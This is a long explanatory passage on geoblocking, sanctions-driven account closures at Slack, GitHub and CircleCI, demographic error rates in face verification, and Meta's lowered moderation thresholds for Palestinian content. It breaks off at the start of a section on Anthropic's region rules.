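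The team loaded 7,081 websites from 16 connections in nine countries, three times over three days in May 2018. They shortlisted sites that loaded every time from the United States but failed every time, in the same way, from the region in question. They then tried the shortlisted sites by hand, and finally used traceroutes to see whether the refusal came from the website's own server or from a machine along the way, such as a government censor's.

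| | Pakistan | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted sites | 52 | 21 |
| Still unavailable when checked by hand | 42 | 19 |
| Refusal confirmed as the website's own | 14 | 13 |

Fourteen sites out of 7,081 is only about 0.2%, but the method was bound to miss many cases. Some of the refusals had little to do with judging foreigners. The websites of Panera Bread and the fuel-price service GasBuddy loaded only in the United States, and an American sandwich chain has few customers in Pakistan. Blocking by the kitchenware shop Williams-Sonoma is harder to justify. Its site loaded in Pakistan, Ukraine and Bulgaria but refused every connection in Botswana, Kenya and South Africa, which have little in common except being in Africa. Nine of the 12 sites that blocked only Pakistan were Indian, and Afroz and colleagues suspect that hacking between the two countries was the reason.

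Traceroutes don't show why sites block countries, so the team also read forums where site owners swap advice. The owners mentioned fraud most often. One complained of orders placed with stolen cards. Another had paid for a service that blocks a list of countries and reported, "Haven't had a single Nigerian order since." He took this as proof that the block worked, but the orders would have stopped even if all of them had been honest. A third could not imagine why anyone in Nigeria would need to see his site. Some owners sent visitors from these countries to a false notice that the site was down, and one redirected Nigerians to the FBI's internet fraud complaints page for amusement. Few companies gave their reasons publicly, but a Canadian bank, President's Choice Financial, told a customer abroad that its site was unavailable there because of security measures.

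The precision of a country-wide block equals the country's base rate of abuse, and none of the website owners quoted in the forums seems to have known that rate. Allison McDonald, who researches these blocks, suggests in an article in The Conversation that the real reason is sometimes convenience, since blocking a whole country can be easier than fixing a vulnerable website.

Other owners block countries because of cost, not suspicion. Afroz and colleagues found that Fastly, a content delivery network, charged more than twice as much to deliver traffic in South Africa as in North America. A business that expects few sales there might decide not to pay, though its guess about revenue may be wrong. The department store Macy's said that people could view its site only from places it delivers to, and it did not answer a customer who wanted to send something to an American address. The team did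 not work out how many blocks were made for each reason.

### Sanctions and the case of Cuba

The third reason site owners block countries is that they worry about violating sanctions. *403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) found country blocking in nearly every country studied, with the highest rates in Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia. Blocking was especially common among banking and finance sites, probably because of US sanctions. The study looked only for the standard refusal pages of content delivery networks, and by that measure 66 of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked Cuba.

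Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, looked for every kind of refusal and found far more refusals. They started with 10,093 websites, mostly from a list of the most popular sites, and kept the 6,396 that they could reach from the United States and Britain. A volunteer in Cuba let them test these from a home connection in May 2023. Cuban lines are slow and unreliable, so they repeated failed tests. They also used traceroutes to separate refusals by the websites from the Cuban government's own censorship, which accounted for 14 sites. That left 546 websites that refused Cuba, about 8.5% of the 6,396, including Spotify, Zoom and PayPal.

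Some of the 546 sites may not have been obeying sanctions, or even blocking Cuba specifically. Only 167 mentioned complying with the embargo anywhere on their sites. Ablove and colleagues also counted any page with the standard "forbidden" code as a country block, and such pages made up most of the total. A site can send the same code because an address has a bad reputation, and all the tests came from one home connection on the country's only public internet provider. Some of these sites could therefore have blocked Cuban users by accident, as happens to CGNAT users elsewhere.

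Many of the blocks imposed because of sanctions went further than the law required. The United States has licensed free online services for Cubans since 2010, and in 2015 it extended the licence to many paid services and allowed online courses up to undergraduate level. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) concludes that no free website should be blocking all of Cuba, but bioRxiv, a free archive of biology papers, did. Among the blocking sites in categories that the US government has tried to exempt, such as technology and education, 44% had a free version.

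Companies call this de-risking, which means leaving a market rather than working out what the rules allow. They have some reason to be nervous. Fines can reach $1 million, paid services remain off limits to certain officials, and nobody has defined an undergraduate-level course. A government can also withdraw a licence it has granted. But Ablove and colleagues found no case in which US authorities had punished anyone for offering a free online service in Cuba, so a blanket block on a free site protects its owner against a very small risk while shutting out people who are allowed to use it.

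Most of those people never learn the reason. Ablove and colleagues report that 88% of blocking sites gave no informative notice. The dating site Match.com lets the connection time out, which in Cuba looks just like a bad line, and explains its embargo policy in terms of service that Cubans can't open. People can also mistake government censorship for blocking by a site. One Cuban who answered the team's questionnaire listed the news site CiberCuba among those blocking Cubans, when the Cuban government was censoring it. Publicity can sometimes get access restored, which a notice would have made easier. TIME reported in 2021 that the email service Mailchimp had reinstated a Cuban activist's account after she went public, a rare exception according to other Cubans the magazine spoke to.

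The questionnaire had only ten respondents, recruited through personal contacts, and half of them were software developers or network administrators, so it is weak evidence about Cubans in general. Respondents thought the blocks did the most harm to their career prospects, online learning and ability to keep up to date. Nine of the ten got round the blocks with VPNs or similar tools. One said that this slowed down their day and made the connection more expensive, and another was afraid of being caught, since the practice counts as illegal in Cuba. VPN users also share an internet address with strangers, which some services treat as suspicious in itself.

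## Account closures at Slack and GitHub, and errors in identity checks

The websites that refused Cuban visitors mostly acted on the visitor's current connection. A service with user accounts also keeps a record of past connections, so it can act on a trip that ended months ago. Slack, a workplace messaging service, did this in December 2018. Seven months later GitHub, where programmers store and share code, made a similar mistake. Both companies acted because of US sanctions law, and both denied having looked at anyone's nationality.

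### Slack and people who had visited Iran

On 19 December 2018 Slack updated the system it used to locate users and closed accounts it linked to embargoed countries. People living outside those countries soon complained. One was a PhD student in Canada who had no teammates in Iran and asked how Slack could know his ethnicity, according to 9to5Mac's *Slack deactivating accounts with Iran links over government regulations*. The Associated Press, in *Slack* (2018), reported complaints from users in Canada and Belgium who said they had only visited Iran.

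Slack wrote in *An apology and an update* (2018) that it determined users' locations mainly from IP addresses and held no data on their nationality or ethnicity. That may well be true, but a history of IP addresses can still identify people by heritage fairly well, even if nobody intends it to. Among people living outside Iran, those most likely to have connected from there are Iranian emigrants visiting their families.

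The lookup table was probably right that many of these people had been in Iran, but Slack wrongly treated a past visit as evidence of where they lived. The mistake could also affect their colleagues. A Slack representative told The Verge that if the primary owner of a workspace (the shared area of one team or company) had an address from an embargoed country, Slack would close the entire workspace. One owner's visit to her parents in Iran could therefore cut off 39 colleagues who had never been there.

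The National Iranian American Council wrote to Slack's chief executive the next day (NIAC, 2018). It asked the company to warn people before closing their accounts and to let them appeal, since there seemed to be no way to do so. Slack replied on 22 December that it had closed the accounts of users of Iranian descent living outside Iran in error. By then it had restored most of these accounts and invited the remaining users to get in touch. It also apologised to the people it had meant to cut off for how it had treated them. Slack would not tell the Associated Press how many users were affected, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate.

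The most useful fix was Slack's change of rule. It announced that it would block connections from embargoed countries but no longer close the accounts behind them, so travellers would regain access when they left. Slack uses the same signal under this rule but checks only the current connection, so it no longer punishes anyone for an old trip, and nobody has to prove where they live. The rule still blocks people whose IP address is listed under the wrong country, and someone in Tehran can get round it with a VPN. A regulator might object to the VPN problem, although closing accounts would not catch a careful VPN user either.

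### GitHub's restrictions and its appeals

In July 2019 GitHub cut off private repositories and paid accounts for users in Crimea, Iran and Syria. Public repositories, where anyone can read a project's code and the history of its changes, stayed open. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the restrictions should depend only on residence and location, not on nationality or heritage, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access in Iran, Syria*. The company repeated this in September in *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019).

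GitHub inferred location from IP addresses and payment history, among other sources. Payment history has the same weakness as the first digits of a card number.

Friedman said that GitHub's understanding of US trade law prevented it from warning users beforehand. A Russian developer in Crimea lost access immediately and could not download his data, according to TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea*. Users could regain access to their private code by making it public. Under GitHub's current trade policy, only free individual accounts have this option, and the change is irreversible. The option does not help a programmer whose code belongs to a client.

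People who had only travelled to a restricted region had to appeal after they got home, whereas Slack's revised rule would have let them back in automatically. TechSpot reported that in July 2019 GitHub already asked them for government photo identification from their country of residence. A later version of GitHub's *Individual Account Appeal Form*, which covers North Korea, Syria, Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, shows how much evidence the company came to want. An applicant had to supply:

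- the city and country where she was at that moment, where she usually lived, and how long she had lived there
- any stay in the listed places in the past 24 months, its length, and her reason for using GitHub while there
- pictures of the front and back of an unexpired photo ID from the country where she lived, with its number
- a photograph of herself holding the ID

This is a lot to ask of someone who only visited family, and it is hardest on migrants. GitHub accepted passports, but it wanted a document from the country of residence. An Iranian student in Canada may have only an Iranian passport, which shows nationality but not residence, and GitHub had promised not to consider nationality.

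GitHub, unusually, has published the results of these appeals. Its *2020 Transparency Report* (2021) gives them by region:

| Appeals in 2020 | Approved | Denied | More information requested | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1,120 | 207 | 55 | 81% |
| Crimea | 804 | 77 | 4 | 91% |
| Syria | 105 | 18 | 1 | 85% |
| Cuba and North Korea | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Region unknown | 88 | 14 | 2 | 85% |
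| All | 2,122 | 316 | 62 | 85% |

An overturn rate (the share of appeals that end with the decision reversed) of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the restrictions were wrong, because the people who appealed were mostly those with a good case. Someone living in Tehran had little reason to appeal, since the rule did cover them. GitHub also counted returned travellers among the approvals, and their restrictions may have been correct when GitHub imposed them.

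The data don't include the total number of accounts GitHub restricted. The 2,122 successful appeals would mean that about 11% of restrictions were wrong or out of date if the total was 20,000, or about 71% if it was 3,000. Either figure would be a minimum, since some people entitled to their accounts must have given up or never seen the form. The data do show that more than two thousand people in one year had lost services that GitHub agreed they could have.

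GitHub received 1,504 appeals in 2021 and 763 in 2022, according to its *2022 Transparency Report*. It approved 79% of the 2022 appeals, slightly below the earlier rate. Of the 153 it denied, 90 concerned Donetsk and Luhansk, parts of Ukraine that the United States had newly sanctioned that year. Many of the people denied in these regions may still have lived there, while others may have fled and had no document from the place where they were staying. GitHub published no reasons for the denials, so it is unclear how many people were in each group. The report's regional approvals and chart don't match the totals in its text, but its regional denials do.

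CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests software, offers less recourse. Its help page *Terms of Service Violation* allows sanctions appeals only for organisations on an annual paid plan. Blocked free users lose access permanently, though their plan has no bearing on whether they are in Belarus. On CircleCI's forum, a user in Warsaw wrote in *Automated access restriction* that the company had restricted his account after his AI agent sent a request through a VPN he had left set to Belarus. He said that he had offered proof of residence, but that the appeal form was broken and automated systems kept closing his requests. His claims are unverified.

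Appeals could not help developers who really lived in Iran, because GitHub had located them correctly. They regained access after GitHub obtained a US government licence to offer all its services there, public and private, free and paid. GitHub announced the licence on 5 January 2021 in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021), when Iranian developers had gone about 17 months without private repositories. The licence excludes people on the US sanctions list and some officials, and the firms that process GitHub's payments may still refuse money from Iran. GitHub's current policy also lists Iran among the places where it may not supply Copilot, its AI programming assistant, without authorisation. Syrian developers waited more than four years longer, until the US relaxed its sanctions and export controls on Syria and GitHub reopened private and paid features there.

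### What sanctions law required

US rules forbid American companies to supply most goods and services to Iran, but they apply to the country and its government, not to Iranians in general. As NIAC pointed out to Slack, an American company may serve Iranians who live in the United States or Canada, as long as they don't pass the service on to Iran. Closing the accounts of emigrants who had visited Iran therefore went further than the law required.

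The legal position inside Iran was less clear. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury, can issue a general licence, which permits a type of transaction without anyone having to apply. OFAC's *General License D-1* (2014) permitted paid services for exchanging "personal communications", such as instant messaging, chat and email. An earlier rule already covered free services. It wasn't obvious whether messages between colleagues counted as personal. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2022) described the term as a gray area that had caused many compliance questions. NIAC took no position on whether the licence covered Slack but urged the company to find out.

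Slack could have sought an answer but instead blocked the whole country. GitHub restricted less, keeping public repositories open while it negotiated with the Treasury for the rest, and contrasted this with companies that cut off sanctioned countries entirely. Some of GitHub's stricter choices, including giving no advance notice and banning downloads of private code, also rested on its own reading of the law. Its policy describes the download ban as following from "our understanding of the law", so a developer who lost years of private work might reasonably ask which rule required the ban.

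The exemptions are detailed, which helps explain the companies' caution. OFAC (2024) treats office software as a tool for communication but payroll software as generally outside the exemption. If a company sells several programs in one package, each must qualify separately. Some software must also fall into particular export-control classes. A firm with a few hundred Iranian users would probably spend more on lawyers than it would ever earn from those users.

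OFAC has since broadened the permission. It dropped the word "personal" in 2022, and in 2024 it wrote the broader version into its regulations, naming collaboration platforms, video conferencing and online learning. Most of what ordinary Iranians would do on a service like Slack now seems to be permitted. Companies that sell such services are expected to take "reasonable, risk-based measures" to keep them from people and bodies under sanctions, a much narrower task than keeping them from everyone in the country. OFAC has also confirmed that the sanctions place no restriction on the Farsi language, so they don't support treating a Farsi keyboard as a sanctions risk.

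### False matches and false non-matches

GitHub used a photo ID and a selfie to settle doubts about users' locations. Companies now widely use similar checks when other signals are uncertain, including Anthropic for some Claude users and OpenAI for organisations that want certain models. Software usually compares the two photos. It turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are, and treats the faces as the same person's if the score is above a threshold.

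Such software can wrongly accept photographs of two different people as the same person (a *false match*) or reject two photographs of one person (a *false non-match*). At this step, an impostor with a stolen passport needs a false match to get in, while a false non-match locks out the real owner. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a service that does this to stop impostors also turns away more real customers.

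The largest public tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) compared faces by country of birth, using 24 countries in seven regions. These countries had seen relatively little long-distance immigration, so birthplace was a reasonable guide to ancestry. False matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the American comparisons by race, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, as HSToday reported. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs caused much of the problem.

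The best algorithms make far fewer errors now than in the 2019 results, but the gaps between groups have persisted. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, quotes an example from a 2022 NIST report. At a threshold where the software wrongly matched Polish men aged 35 to 50 once in 25,000 comparisons, it wrongly matched Nigerian women aged 65 and over about once in 35, a rate roughly 700 times as high. NIST has continued to compare algorithms by age, sex and race in *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025.

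These numbers are easy to misapply to honest users. A high false match rate harms a Nigerian woman if someone steals her passport, because a thief of similar age and background has a much better chance of passing as her. It doesn't harm her when she holds up her own passport, and may even make the check slightly easier to pass.

False matches can lock her out directly if the service also searches for duplicates, comparing each new selfie with the faces on accounts it has already banned. Such a search would appeal to a provider worried about resellers with thousands of accounts. Suppose that the banned list contains 100 people of the user's own sex, age group and origin, and that the comparisons are independent. At one false match in 25,000, the chance that an honest newcomer resembles at least one of them is

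$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{25{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.4\%$$

At one in 35, the same calculation gives about 94%. No sensible vendor would run a search at that threshold, and few banned accounts are likely to belong to elderly Nigerian women. But the example shows that a threshold tested on one population can fail in another, so a service that searches for duplicates should ask its vendor for false match rates by country.

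The relevant error rate for an ordinary selfie check is the false non-match rate, which differs much less between groups. In the 2019 study, the differences between groups were often less than threefold, and the rate depended more on the algorithm. Verihubs draws the same conclusion from the 2022 report, in which false non-match rates varied more between algorithms than between groups. Choosing a better vendor would therefore help honest users more than correcting the bias of a poor one.

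Even so, a threefold difference matters when a service checks many people, and poor image quality probably makes it worse. NIST found higher false non-match rates for people born in Africa and the Caribbean when it used photographs taken at border crossings, which are poorer than those submitted with applications. A selfie taken on a cheap phone in a dim room is more like a border photograph than an application photograph. An annex to the NIST study, *False negative rates by country for global application and border crossing photos* (2019), lists the rates for all 24 countries.

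### People without the right document

Users without an identity document cannot reach the face comparison. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official identification. Most lived in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and around half were children, so several hundred million adults could not begin such a check. Few of them are likely to be paying for software subscriptions, but their exclusion matters more as free services and cheap phones reach poorer users. Missing documents can easily exclude more people than software errors do. In a country where 10% of adults have no ID, a document requirement excludes that 10%, while errors in the face comparison exclude perhaps 1%.

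People who have an identity document may still fail the check. GitHub refused expired documents, and a refugee or political exile may be unable to renew a passport without approaching the government they fled. GitHub also warned that it could not process blurry or incomplete pictures of documents, which are harder to avoid with an old phone and a worn paper card.

Vendors list the documents they accept but rarely publish how often they reject genuine ones from each country. User complaints can't supply these rates because they don't establish what caused the problem. For the Claude users with Russian documents, the software might have misread the documents, or it might have read them correctly and the company then acted on the information in them. Measuring the problem would require separate counts, by issuing country, of failed document checks, failed face checks and decisions made after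 a successful check.

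## Meta's moderation of Arabic and Palestinian content

In content moderation, as in identity checks, a wrong result can come from faulty software or from a company's decision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses programs called classifiers to estimate how likely a post or comment is to break the rules, and hides or removes anything that scores above a threshold. In October 2023, Meta began setting that threshold for Instagram comments according to where they came from.

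### From 80% to 25%

Hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, Wall Street Journal, 21 October 2023) describes Meta's response. Managers made the automatic filters stricter, but a Meta manager said the comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories. Meta then tightened the filters again, only for the Palestinian territories.

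Meta's system normally needed 80% certainty that a comment broke the rules before acting on it. *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) reports that Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone.

Meta has confirmed only part of this. In December 2023 it told the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its moderation decisions, that it had lowered its thresholds for content "originating in Israel and Gaza across all languages". The change covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, according to the Board's decisions *Al-Shifa Hospital* and *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. Neither decision gives percentages or mentions a stricter level for Palestinians. Meta also admitted to a lower threshold in a January 2024 letter to US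 senator Elizabeth Warren, but again did not acknowledge a separate threshold for Palestinians, according to the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024).

There is little doubt about the second cut, because a Meta spokesperson explained the reason for it to the Journal, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. The exact percentages come from the Journal's reporting. Meta called its changes temporary, but it had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023.

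### What a lower threshold does to innocent comments

Lowering the threshold makes the system also hide comments that are less likely to break the rules. The second cut to the threshold added comments that the system scored as 25% to 40% likely to break them. If those scores are accurate, 60% to 75% of the added comments broke no rules.

An invented example shows how the errors build up. Suppose that 100,000 comments come from one place and about 11% of them break the rules. The classifier scores 4,000 comments above 80%, and 90% of those break the rules. It scores another 5,000 between 40% and 80%, of which 60% break the rules, and another 5,000 between 25% and 40%, of which 32% do.

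| Threshold (invented figures) | Violating comments hidden | Innocent comments hidden | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,600 | 400 | 90% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 6,600 | 2,400 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 8,200 | 5,800 | 59% | 6.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% more than doubles the number of violating comments hidden, but multiplies the number of innocent comments hidden by more than 14. The last step, from 40% to 25%, hides 1,600 more violating comments and 3,400 more innocent ones.

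Lowering the threshold is not wrong in itself. A threat against a neighbour during a war can do much more harm than a hidden comment, and a company might reasonably accept wrongly hiding two comments to stop one threat. But honest commenters in the place with the lowest threshold bear the mistakes. In the example, an innocent comment from there is more than twice as likely to be hidden as one from a place with a 40% threshold.

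### How good were Meta's reasons?

Meta's spokesperson said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, and that the company lowered the threshold there to match its results elsewhere. The statistical case for this is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. A classifier's training data comes from ordinary times, when abuse is fairly rare. If abuse suddenly becomes much more common, a score of 40% understates the real risk, just as a cough is stronger evidence of flu during an epidemic.

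Suppose the scores were accurate before the war and that abusive comments still looked the way they used to. A comment with score *s* then has a real 80% chance of breaking the rules once the odds of abuse have risen by a factor of

$$k = \frac{0.8/0.2}{s/(1-s)}$$

*k* is 6 for a score of 40% and 12 for a score of 25%. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, though it is unclear whether this means all comments or only hateful ones. If hateful comments rose that much and the rest did not, the cut to 40% may have kept the system about as certain as before. The cut to 25% would need a twelvefold rise, which is above the reported range but not impossible for the area where Meta saw the most abuse. If all comments rose by the same factor, the odds did not change and neither cut can be justified this way.

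The Journal reported that Meta's tools also worked badly in Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data. Whether this justifies a lower threshold depends on how the classifier fails. If it scores real abuse in the dialect too low, a lower threshold corrects the mistake, but if it can't tell abuse from ordinary speech, a lower threshold mostly hides ordinary speech. If only 15% of the comments in the example's 25–40% band were abusive, the last cut would hide almost six innocent comments for every violating one. Finding out which problem the classifier has would require a sample of comments from that band, checked by people who know the dialect, and Meta has not published one.

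Matching results elsewhere is also a choice about fairness. The aim is to leave a similar amount of abuse visible in each place, which protects readers, including Palestinian readers, but leads to a higher false positive rate in places that produce more abuse. Some Meta staff objected in an internal forum for Muslim employees. One wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed", since Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world.

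### BSR's review of May 2021

Meta already had reason to expect errors in Arabic. In May 2021, evictions of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to protests, rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza, and many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were silencing them. After the Oversight Board called for an independent examination, Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published its review in September 2022. BSR interviewed staff and affected people, studied individual cases, and analysed internal data on moderation in Arabic and Hebrew.

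BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate, probably in large part because of US terrorism law and because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta more often left violating posts up in Hebrew than in Arabic, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly removed some Israelis' posts or restricted their accounts.

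BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, partly because they had learned from the decisions of human reviewers who did not always understand it. Meta also may not have sent posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. In one case, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. Palestinians were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Each mistaken removal could also add a strike to the user's account and limit how many people saw the account. Users who never appealed kept their false strikes.

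These findings are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. BSR published no error rates, saying the data Meta had shared were not good enough for detailed disclosure. It adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but not for how much they posted, and it had no figures on how often each group broke the rules. If Arabic speakers wrote far more about the fighting, they would have more wrongful removals per person even if the system were equally accurate in both languages.

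BSR found no sign of intentional bias, in which a company deliberately treats some people differently, but it found several instances of unintentional bias, which resembles disparate impact in US credit law. One was Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which bans praise for groups on a list based largely on US terrorism designations. Hamas governs Gaza, so Palestinians can easily break this rule when they discuss their own politics, and the penalties are especially steep.

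Rights groups welcomed the review but rejected its account of intent. Their joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2022) described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR looked for hostility among staff and found none, but the rights groups had been warning Meta about the same errors for years. A company that knowingly leaves an error in place has made some sort of choice, though not necessarily a hostile one.

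The 2023 threshold change is harder to place in BSR's two categories. Meta deliberately treated people differently by place, setting a lower threshold for the Palestinian territories than for anywhere else. Its stated motive was to reduce abuse, and there is no evidence of ill will. Citibank's reviewers also had a stated anti-fraud purpose when they singled out Armenian surnames. That purpose was not a defense under US credit law, but no similar law covers Instagram comments in Ramallah.

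In its reply, Meta (2022) committed to 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and to parts of four others, said it was studying six, and declined one. It added that none of this was an admission that the findings were right. It said it had launched a Hebrew classifier, but warned that less widely spoken languages offer less text to train on. Shtaya writes that soon after 7 October 2023, Meta admitted internally that it was not using the Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments because the classifier had too little data.

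### Language errors and location errors

Meta's first cut, to a 40% threshold, probably had little effect on hostile Hebrew comments on Instagram, because without a classifier those comments had no score to compare with the threshold. On paper, the cut treated Israel and its neighbours alike.

In late October 2023, Instagram could therefore treat a comment worse because of its language, its place of origin, or both. The table assumes that the thresholds applied to every language, which is what Meta told the Board about its wider measures.

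| Comment | Quality of the classifier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian Arabic, from Ramallah | Probably weak in the dialect | 25% |
| English, from Ramallah | Presumably good | 25% |
| Palestinian Arabic, from Berlin | Probably weak in the dialect | 80% |
| Hebrew, from Tel Aviv | Hostile speech classifier not in use | 40%, with no score to apply it to |
| English, from Berlin | Presumably good | 80% |

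Comparing English comments from Ramallah and Berlin would isolate the effect of location, and comparing Arabic and English comments from Berlin would isolate the effect of language. Better training data and reviewers who know the dialect would reduce language errors everywhere, but only changing the threshold would help someone in Ramallah who writes perfect English.

In March 2024 Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders asked Meta for much of the data such a comparison requires. They requested the number and share of posts it had removed in Arabic and English from Palestine and in Hebrew and English from Israel, and the share of Arabic posts it had wrongly removed and then reinstated. They also asked for every case in the previous five years in which Meta had changed a threshold for a specific country or territory. Meta's January reply had given one combined figure, more than 2.2 million pieces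 of Hebrew and Arabic content removed or marked as disturbing in the first nine days. Some of the missing numbers probably exist, since Meta had told BSR that it monitors wrongful removals during a crisis. But even Meta may have known little about the accuracy of its Hebrew moderation. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reported that the company had a system for measuring accuracy in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

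### The cases Human Rights Watch collected

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) contains the largest collection of individual cases from those months. In October 2023 the organisation asked people, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to send evidence of online censorship of any view on Israel and Palestine. Its researchers checked 1,285 emailed reports and excluded those with too little evidence or with possible incitement, which left 1,050 cases. Meta had suppressed peaceful support for Palestine in 1,049 of them and removed support for Israel in one.

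That ratio doesn't measure bias, and Human Rights Watch warned that its cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. People chose whether to write in, and supporters of Israel were probably less likely to follow or trust an organisation that accuses the Israeli government of apartheid. Communications blackouts also made it hard for people in Gaza to submit cases. Because the researchers kept only wrongful restrictions, the collection can't show what share of Meta's decisions were wrong. It shows that serious errors were common enough for one call for cases to find a thousand in under two months.

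Most of the cases in the collection were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries, so neither weak Arabic classifiers nor a special Palestinian threshold is likely to have caused most of them. Human Rights Watch blamed the dangerous organisations policy, inconsistent exceptions for newsworthy posts, government requests and heavy reliance on automation. The dangerous organisations policy applies to a post because of its subject, regardless of the author's location or language. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal against the restriction on their account.

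### Two decisions by the Oversight Board

The Board's first expedited decisions, in December 2023, dealt with one post from each side of the conflict. In the Al-Shifa case, an Instagram user shared a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital. Meta's classifier removed it as too graphic. The user appealed, and the system automatically rejected the appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. No person reviewed the post at either stage. Meta restored it with a warning screen only after the Board picked the case.

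The Board thought the lower threshold may have made such errors worse. The evidence for that is thin in this case, because the classifier scored the post with high confidence and might have removed it under the old threshold too. The automatic appeal is the clearer fault, because running the same classifier again is unlikely to reveal its mistake. The Board accepted that a company may temporarily put safety first in a crisis, but not that this justified removing graphic posts that drew attention to possible war crimes.

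The other case concerned a Facebook post with a video of a woman begging Hamas kidnappers for her life, which urged people to understand the horror of the attack. The threshold probably played no part in its removal, because Meta had put the video in a bank of banned footage and software removed every copy. When families began to share such videos to plead for the hostages, Meta made an exception around 20 October, at first only for accounts on a special review list. It extended the exception to ordinary users on 16 November but did not announce the change until 5 December.

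Meta had softened the automatic removals by not adding strikes for videos that matched its bank. The Board approved of this but said it was not enough, and overturned both removals. Meta said it would take no further action because it had already reinstated the content, PBS reported. Two hand-picked cases cannot show how often Meta was wrong, although the Board called them representative of the appeals it was getting from the region.

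### What Meta has changed since

In November 2024 Meta launched a system that detects a post's Arabic dialect and sends the post to reviewers likely to understand it. BSR had asked for better routing of this kind two years earlier. The system should reduce the language errors, at least in posts that reach a human. Meta (2025), the final update on BSR's review, says the company expects fewer mistakes but gives no measurements.

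The update counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as needing no further action. The 16 include four that Meta had carried out by September 2022 and previously listed under "no further action". Meta also dropped two projects for lack of resources. One would have given users more specific reasons when Meta penalises them, and the other would have counted hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts.

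Two rule changes may matter more than the routing. In July 2024 Meta stopped automatically treating the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise when people used it for someone on its list of dangerous individuals. The Board had pointed out that Arabic speakers also use the word in mourning. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus enforcement on illegal content and severe violations, and it loosened its rules on hateful speech.

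Cristiano (2026), in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, doubts that the 2025 changes help Palestinians, since Meta still treats breaches of its dangerous organisations policy as severe. He studied 3,520 cases that users had reported to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that campaigns against Meta's moderation and published the study. Meta had applied the dangerous organisations policy in 57% of the cases where he could identify the policy used. It admitted a wrongful removal in 14 cases before 7 October 2023 and in 248 afterwards. Cristiano concludes that moderation became less accurate, though Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes. The study gives inconsistent totals for restored posts, 926 in one passage and 347 in another. As with the Human Rights Watch collection, people chose whether to report.

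More recent counts have the same weakness. Reports to 7amleh about all platforms fell from 307 in May 2026 to 114 in June, but 7amleh's *Quarterly Report April* (2026) cautions that people may simply have reported less. Disputes over war footage have continued elsewhere. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, published on 1 September 2026, concerns Meta's removal of videos that two Instagram users had posted to raise awareness.

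Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot earn money from their posts on Meta's platforms, even if they follow the rules, according to a 7amleh report that Middle East Eye covered in 2026. Because this restriction depends only on location, a better Arabic classifier or a higher threshold would not lift it.

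## Anthropic's region rules, identity checks and location signals

Anthropic's oldest restriction on Claude, like Meta's rule on earnings in the West Bank and Gaza, depends only on where a person is. Anthropic publishes a list of the countries and regions it serves, and its consumer terms require users to comply with it. Since 2025, the company has added a rule about who owns a business customer and a check of identity documents. In October 2026, people living in listed countries began reporting that they had lost their accounts after an identity check.

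### The list of supported regions

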